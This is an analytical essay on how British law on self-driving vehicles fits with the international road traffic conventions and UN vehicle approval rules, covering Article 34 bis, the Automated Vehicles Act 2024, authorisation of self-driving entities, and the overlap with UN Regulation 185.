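Suppose Britain has authorised a car to drive itself on motorways and its owner takes it through the Channel Tunnel. On the M20 to Folkestone, the system has the necessary technical approval and complies with British operating rules. Article 34 bis therefore treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied, and the owner can be a user-in-charge.

At Calais, the equipment is the same and its UN approval may still be valid, but the British authorisation has no effect in France. The system must comply with French legislation on operation, which may permit the same use, permit it only on certain roads or not permit it at all. If French law does not permit the use, the owner has to drive. A vehicle without a steering wheel could continue under its own control only if French law allowed it to.

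The same limit means that if France allows people to watch films while a particular system drives, French visitors cannot rely on that permission in Britain. This supports the Commissions' position more directly than the reference to legislation on operation does, because it rules out any argument under the Vienna Convention that one country's permission for vehicles to travel without a driver binds another country.

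A car taken by ferry from Holyhead to Dublin would be in a different legal position. Ireland is a party only to the Geneva Convention, which has no equivalent of Article 34 bis. Whether the car could drive itself there would depend on Irish law and on how Ireland interprets the Convention. The UK considers the Convention flexible enough to allow this, but its view does not bind Ireland.

### Whether the UK accepted the amendment

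The government put the amendment before Parliament on 12 October 2021 (UK Parliament, *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS*, 2021). According to the cover of the Command Paper, the official document containing the text, the UK had not accepted the amendment.

The statement on the cover described the position while Parliament was considering the text, and was not a refusal. The Department for Transport gave no reasons for refusing. It wrote that the UK belonged to a consensus of parties that would accept the amendment, and had taken "a leading role" in proposing a draft that suited its requirements. The UK was not one of the seven formal proposers, so that role was presumably in the earlier negotiations in WP.1.

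The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic*, the official record of the treaty, shows that the UK notified its acceptance of the amendment on 11 January 2022. The UK had little need to do so, because an amendment succeeds unless at least one-third of the parties reject it or call for a conference within 12 months, and it then takes effect six months later for every party that has done neither. The 12 months ended in the same week as the UK's notification. Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, gives the date of entry into force as 14 July 2022.

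The Commissions' argument for British conditions did not depend on the acceptance of Article 34 bis. Without the article, the Vienna Convention would still have required a driver, and nothing in it would have obliged Britain to excuse the person in the driving seat because a foreign authority had approved the equipment. The greater risk would have been to Britain's freedom to allow vehicles with no user-in-charge, which would have depended on the government's generous reading of "driver". The department maintained that both conventions already allowed such vehicles and called the amendment "merely clarificatory", a description that is more accurate for a car with someone ready to take over than for an empty one.

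### WP.1's resolutions

WP.1 also adopts non-binding resolutions that record how its members think countries should apply the conventions. Its resolution of 20 September 2018 on highly and fully automated vehicles offered a flexible way to interpret both conventions where there is no human driver in the usual sense. It recommended, among other things, that automated driving systems operate only within their operational design domain. Because the resolution also covers the Geneva Convention, it remains useful in countries to which Article 34 bis does not apply.

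By the time the UK ratified the convention, WP.1's members had also agreed that the duty to minimise other activities did not require another amendment. According to the UK government, they accepted that a driver could do something else while the system was driving if it did not prevent them from responding to a demand to take over and was consistent with the prescribed use of the system. Sleeping would fail this test, but reading emails on the car's built-in screen could meet it, particularly as an ALKS has to clear the screen when it issues a transition demand. WP.1 also accepted the use of a hand-held phone to park a car by remote control, despite the convention's ban on drivers using such phones in a moving vehicle.

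Turning these principles into a resolution took several years. The UK co-sponsored a discussion paper in January 2018 and a draft text in March 2019, according to papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs. It also co-sponsored a July 2021 version with eight other countries. The text was still a draft in September 2022, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the ninth session* (2024) refers to a 2022 resolution alongside the 2018 one, so WP.1 appears to have adopted the text later in 2022.

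The drafts referred to activities "undertaken by the driver", whereas the Commissions designed the role of user-in-charge for somebody who is not driving. Both approaches require the person to be ready to take over, so the practical result is similar. But a resolution on what drivers may do does not establish whether they are criminally liable for the system's mistakes, so Britain has to settle that in its own legislation.

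### The proposed new instrument

A group of experts under WP.1 is working on a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic. Under the ambitious timetable in UNECE's *Programme of work of the Group of Experts* (2022), the group was to assess the road safety problems by May 2022, recommend a type of instrument by December 2022 and draft an initial set of legal provisions by May 2023. It could postpone any of these dates.

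The agenda for December 2024 suggests that the group had not settled some basic concepts. It proposed further discussion of the term "driver", the roles of humans while a system is driving, and what to do about traffic rules written as duties of drivers. Sweden and the UK had presented a line-by-line review of the two conventions and the two resolutions that August. The work is slow because the conventions address so many rules to the driver. For each rule, the group has to consider whether the system can perform the duty, whether a person must still perform it, or whether it no longer serves a purpose.

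In January 2024, the UK, Finland and Germany submitted a paper to WP.1 on the safety of remotely managing vehicles that do not need a driver inside.

The United Nations' timetable *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) lists a meeting for 9 December 2025, more than two years after the original deadline for draft provisions. WP.1 does not appear to have adopted an instrument since then, but WP.29 adopted its technical rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers will therefore probably be able to obtain an internationally recognised approval for a driverless vehicle before countries have agreed how a driver's duties apply to it.

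## International approval and British authorisation

To deal with the two bodies of international law, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended in their 2022 report that Britain make two separate decisions. Britain would first approve the vehicle, largely under international rules, and then decide independently whether the vehicle may legally drive itself.

### Approving the vehicle

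A manufacturer could begin the approval stage by obtaining UN type approval for the driving system, for example under Regulation 157. If the system had no UN approval, the manufacturer could instead apply to a new domestic technical approval scheme, which the Commissions asked the Secretary of State for Transport to set up. Both routes led to GB whole vehicle approval.

That approval could add British requirements, provided they did not repeat what a UN certificate already covered. The Commissions suggested extra data storage, collision detection and continuing reports of adverse incidents. The authority could also ask whether the manufacturer intended the vehicle to be self-driving, which would help it identify vehicles that needed the second stage.

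Wayve, a British developer of driving software, wanted a domestic route because it was unsure how international rules would evolve. It believed early deployments would suffer if the UN route were the only one. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research wanted stringent approval but warned against diverging too far from other markets, since Britain builds many cars for export.

These concerns apply at different times. In January 2022 the UN had regulated only lane keeping, so a British standard for driverless shuttles would not have conflicted with an international one. Once an international standard existed, a separate British one would make exporters do much of the work twice. The Commissions kept both routes but urged the government to harmonise them, as far as was practicable and safe, as international standards emerged.

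The Law Commissions left open how the domestic scheme would assess a vehicle. It could use a detailed list of specifications, as most UN Regulations do, or the applicant could present a full safety case and the authority could choose how to assess it, as with the existing exemptions for new technologies. The second method is close to the one the UN later chose for Regulation 185.

The Commissions also changed their minds about what the authority should approve. In 2020 they proposed approving an automated driving system (ADS), which its developer could install in a specified type of vehicle. Five AI, a software developer, replied that small adjustments to the control system change how the vehicle handles, and that the position of the sensors affects what the system perceives. Connected Places Catapult, an innovation centre, added that the mounting points affect how much debris collects on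 the sensors. An approved system could therefore be unsafe in an approved car, and under the 2022 scheme the authority approves the whole automated vehicle.

A software company can still take part by using the multi-stage procedure familiar to builders of buses and lorries. One firm obtains approval for an incomplete vehicle, and another for the completed one. This suits companies that adapt other firms' cars, as Waymo did with the Chrysler Pacificas in its Phoenix taxi service.

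### Authorising it to drive itself

Approval would allow a company to sell the car, but it would not change the legal position of anyone inside. For that the company would need authorisation, and a British authority would ask three questions:

1. When the automated feature is engaged, can the vehicle drive itself safely and in compliance with traffic law, even if nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives?
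2. Does the vehicle have the support of a suitable Authorised Self-Driving Entity (ASDE)?
3. Can the ASDE assure the vehicle's safety and its compliance with British law throughout its lifetime?

The authority would assess each feature separately. A car might have a motorway feature that needs a user-in-charge and a parking feature that works with nobody in the driving seat. The authorisation would therefore specify each feature, describe its operational design domain and state whether it needs a user-in-charge.

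The ASDE would need a good reputation and enough money to respond to improvement notices, pay fines and organise a recall. Some consultees feared that this would exclude smaller firms, so the Commissions were willing to accept insurance instead of cash reserves. The company would also submit a safety case and an equality impact assessment.

The vehicle would have to record its location whenever it detected a collision or the ADS switched on or off. Regulation 157 requires a record of the time but, because of privacy concerns, not the location. The Commissions thought Britain needed both, because witnesses to a minor collision that the system had missed could rarely give a time precise enough to match against the vehicle's data.

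The main reason for a second stage was that authorisation would remove the human's criminal liability for the driving. There was no international agreement on which specific road rules an automated vehicle must follow or who was liable if it broke them. The Commissions also wanted a sharp line between driver assistance and self-driving. In their summary of the joint report, they cited research showing that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to take part in it, and argued that the law should not blame a person for missing a hazard after their attention has drifted.

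The law firm Burges Salmon supported the scheme by comparing it with existing law, in which vehicle approval is international and driving standards are national, "including where appropriate mutual recognition of driving licences". Mutual recognition does not entirely help the Commissions' case, because a country that recognises a foreign licence trusts a foreign examiner to judge a human driver. Britain therefore needs a reason to treat a foreign judgement about software differently. The best reason is probably that Britain can prosecute a visitor who drives badly but cannot prosecute software, so before the vehicle sets off it has to find a company that will answer for the driving.

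### A car approved in Germany

If a manufacturer obtains German approval for a car's automated lane keeping system (ALKS) under UN Regulation 157, Britain must accept that certificate for the system. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) then considers the whole car, including its other UN approvals and any additional British requirements. If it grants GB approval, dealers can sell the car and owners can register it. An owner who switches on the ALKS is still the driver and has to watch the road.

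The manufacturer next applies for authorisation, naming itself as the ASDE. If it succeeds, the owner becomes a user-in-charge whenever the ALKS is driving on a motorway, and can look away from the road. If the British authority refuses because the system ignores temporary speed limits on overhead gantries, the German certificate and the GB approval remain valid and the car stays on sale, but its owner has to drive.

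In 2020 the Commissions proposed that the authority could classify a rejected feature as driver assistance. Consultees objected that a feature designed to work without a driver might be unsafe with one. The Commissions accepted this, so refusal means only that the vehicle may not drive itself. The owner must still by law watch the road, even though the equipment was designed to let people look away. Marketing law reduces the risk of confusion by barring the manufacturer from selling the car as self-driving.

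If the British authority considered an ALKS unsafe even with an attentive driver, refusing authorisation would not take the car off the market. The Commissions pointed instead to Article 10 of the 1958 Agreement, under which Britain would negotiate with Germany and, if that failed, go to binding arbitration. They understood such disputes to be rare, because the parties usually agree on what a regulation means before adopting it.

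Arbitration would suit a case in which German officials had misunderstood British traffic rules when confirming that a vehicle complied with them. Article 10 covers only disputes about interpretation and application, so arbitration would be of little use if the officials had applied the regulation correctly but the regulation itself was too weak. Britain could then stop applying the regulation, if its trade agreements allowed, but only after a year's notice. For a car from the EU, the power in the UK-EU trade agreement to restrict vehicles that present a serious risk would probably work faster than either.

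### What the 2024 Act changed

Parliament kept the two stages, type approval and authorisation. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on how to put the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 into practice, describes them as separate but gives both jobs to the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA). The Commissions had thought the VCA would probably do both.

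Under the self-driving test in section 1 of the Act, the maker or adapter of the vehicle must intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so "safely and legally" using that feature. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. The Commissions' version referred to monitoring in general. The Act's wording makes it clearer that control centre staff can watch a driverless taxi without it being classed as a conventional vehicle. The test also depends on location and circumstances, so a car could pass it for motorways but not for city streets.

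The Commissions had regarded the required level of safety as a political question and left it to ministers, who would publish a standard. The Act sets a minimum by requiring ministers to write a statement of safety principles that aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for their use to make roads safer. According to the Department for Transport's June 2026 consultation on the statement, the first standard is already higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

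The Act kept the Commissions' proposal for the ASDE almost unchanged. The ASDE must be of good repute and good financial standing, as the Commissions recommended, and competent to carry out its duties. It must also ensure that its vehicles continue to pass the self-driving test throughout their lives. The Act adds detail on transition demands, requiring that they be perceptible, as far as reasonably practicable, to people with disabilities who could legally be users-in-charge, and that the vehicle deal safely with a user who does not respond.

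The Act leaves much of the rest to regulations, in which ministers can decide what an application must contain, what information a vehicle must collect and how a company can appeal. The Commissions made specific proposals on all three, including a safety case and an equality impact assessment in the application, records of the vehicle's location, and 12 weeks to appeal instead of the 14 days allowed for type approval decisions. In December 2025 the Department for Transport was still asking what evidence an application should include.

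The domestic technical approval scheme changed most. The department does not mention a separate scheme in its account of the Act. Instead, section 91 allows ministers to amend the existing type approval requirements to suit self-driving vehicles. Ministers could use this power to create the route that Wayve wanted, but the department expects British requirements to be "closely linked" to the UN's work. Firms with small fleets can use other national routes, which are limited to 250 or 500 vehicles a year, depending on the category, or just under 1,500 for some cars and vans. Vehicles can also be approved individually.

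### Progress by December 2026

Britain cannot yet authorise a vehicle under the Act. The authorisation regime should be in place in the second half of 2027, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. The consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, and the government has promised another on the authorisation process. The call for evidence closed in March, but the government had not formally responded by the time the law firm Simmons & Simmons published *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* in the summer.

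GB type approval is further advanced and has applied to new models since February 2024. The provisional approvals for older models were due to expire by February 2026. The Department for Transport takes most of its technical requirements for cars from UN Regulations, so how it treats automated systems will depend mainly on the UN standards that Britain applies. The department has asked whether the approval schemes need amending before manufacturers can deploy automated vehicles.

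Passenger services have moved faster because the Act gives them their own permits, which the Commissions also proposed. The department laid the permit regulations before Parliament on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport and Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles closed consultation*. A pilot programme began in May, as reported in Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) examines who decides whether to allow these services in London and discusses criteria for consent, including congestion, accessibility and passenger safety.

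Wayve and Uber have launched a taxi service in London, but *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* (Wilson, 2026) describes it as supervised. If the supervisor is ready to intervene immediately, the taxi does not count as travelling autonomously under the Act.

The government has made regulations that reserve certain marketing terms for authorised or listed vehicles, according to GovDiff (2026), which reproduces government web pages. The manufacturer of the rejected ALKS car could not legally use those terms to sell it.

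### The overlap with Regulation 185

The Commissions' scheme depends on approval and authorisation assessing different things. The Commissions accepted that authorisation must not repeat the checks made at approval, because Article 3(2) of the 1958 Agreement forbids further testing or documentation. But they thought Britain could require new tests and documents on issues that approval had not covered. In 2022 the distinction was fairly clear, because UN approval mostly involved checking a system against technical specifications, while the British authority would review a safety case.

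Under Regulation 185, the approval authority reviews a safety case too. The regulation's general standard is a competent and careful human driver, as in the draft British principles.

Parts of British authorisation would duplicate UN approval. The Department for Transport has suggested that an ASDE could prove its competence by submitting a documented safety management system, but a manufacturer with approval under Regulation 185 will already have had one audited. In 2022 the Commissions gave continuing reports of adverse incidents as an example of an extra British condition, but this is now largely a UN requirement. The approval authority also has to assess abilities described in several of the ten draft safety principles, such as keeping control of the vehicle and responding to hazards.

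A manufacturer could therefore argue that Article 3(2) rules out much of the second stage, because a British request for the same safety case would be a demand for further documentation, whatever the government called it. The argument is strongest for a vehicle without a steering wheel. The owner of an ALKS car that fails to gain authorisation can still drive it, but nobody can drive a taxi that has no steering wheel. If Britain refused to authorise the taxi, it would be accepting the vehicle onto its market while preventing anyone from using it on the road.

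Approval authorities may also start to assess driving much as Britain plans to. According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch authority, RDW, is considering whether to judge ALKS by the standard of a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. In Britain, the VCA and the agency that runs driving tests have adapted the examiners' framework for automated vehicles. They intend to use it first for pilots, and the department expects it to support authorisation later. A car could then be given something like a driving test in the Netherlands for approval and another in Britain for authorisation.

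Britain can reply that a test on Dutch roads does not establish how the car will drive on British ones. Under one draft principle, vehicles must take account of the territory where they operate, and any data on human drivers should be sufficiently representative of drivers in Great Britain. This is a good answer if the manufacturer has shown RDW only that the car obeys Dutch and German rules. If the manufacturer has also shown RDW that the car obeys British rules, the approval already covers the issue. Britain then has a weaker case for asking for the same evidence again, and may have to challenge the approval instead of repeating the test.

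The Highway Code could cause a more direct conflict. Under the first draft principle, vehicles should follow the Code as well as traffic law, but Regulation 157 permits a shorter gap to the vehicle in front than the Code advises. If Britain refused to authorise an ALKS solely for leaving the shorter gap, it could call the refusal a judgement about driving. The manufacturer could answer that the UN had already settled the question by specifying a minimum gap, and that Britain was imposing a stricter technical standard.

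The length of the transition period raises a similar difficulty. Regulation 157 requires at least ten seconds, but the draft of Regulation 185 set no minimum and left the manufacturer to justify its choice in the safety case. The Department for Transport has asked whether Britain should set a figure. If a foreign authority accepted eight seconds and Britain insisted on ten, Britain would be entitled to decide how long a person remains immune from prosecution after the alert begins. Requiring the system itself to wait ten seconds would be harder to defend, because that would mean changing approved equipment.

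This objection does not seem to apply to other British requirements. UN approval does not establish whether a company can pay British fines, whether it complies with British data protection law, or whether the person in the driving seat is a driver or a user-in-charge. Britain can also license the operators of vehicles with no user-in-charge. The objection is also weaker against Britain's powers to fine an ASDE or suspend an authorisation after a vehicle has driven badly, because Article 3(2) concerns the conditions for placing a product on the market.

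The government has not published a detailed legal answer on the overlap. In June 2026 the Department for Transport said it favoured alignment with standards such as the UN regulation. It rejected a safety standard higher than "careful and competent" partly because developers might face requirements beyond the international ones, which would slow authorisation. This argument concerns cost and delay, and does not establish how much Article 3(2) allows. The department also said that type approval would include scrutiny under the regulation, which implies that Britain intends to apply it.

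Approvals under the regulation could reach Britain early in 2027, months before authorisation is available, unless Britain opts out under the United Nations notice of July 2026. Until authorisation is available, a person using an approved system in a privately owned car will still be the car's driver.

The VCA could avoid some duplication by reusing evidence from the approval stage, and the department has asked for views on this option. Reuse would be simple if the VCA had granted the UN approval itself, but if a foreign authority had granted it, the VCA might not have the safety case. It could then invite the manufacturer to submit the existing safety case, which would be easier to reconcile with Article 3(2) than requiring a new one.

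Car makers do not appear to believe that UN approval already settles how people may use these vehicles. Their international association, OICA, called for further harmonisation on the use of automated driving technology when WP.29 discussed the draft in March 2026, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The UN's drafting group has also listed a review of the mutual recognition provisions as future work, according to a May 2026 document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.
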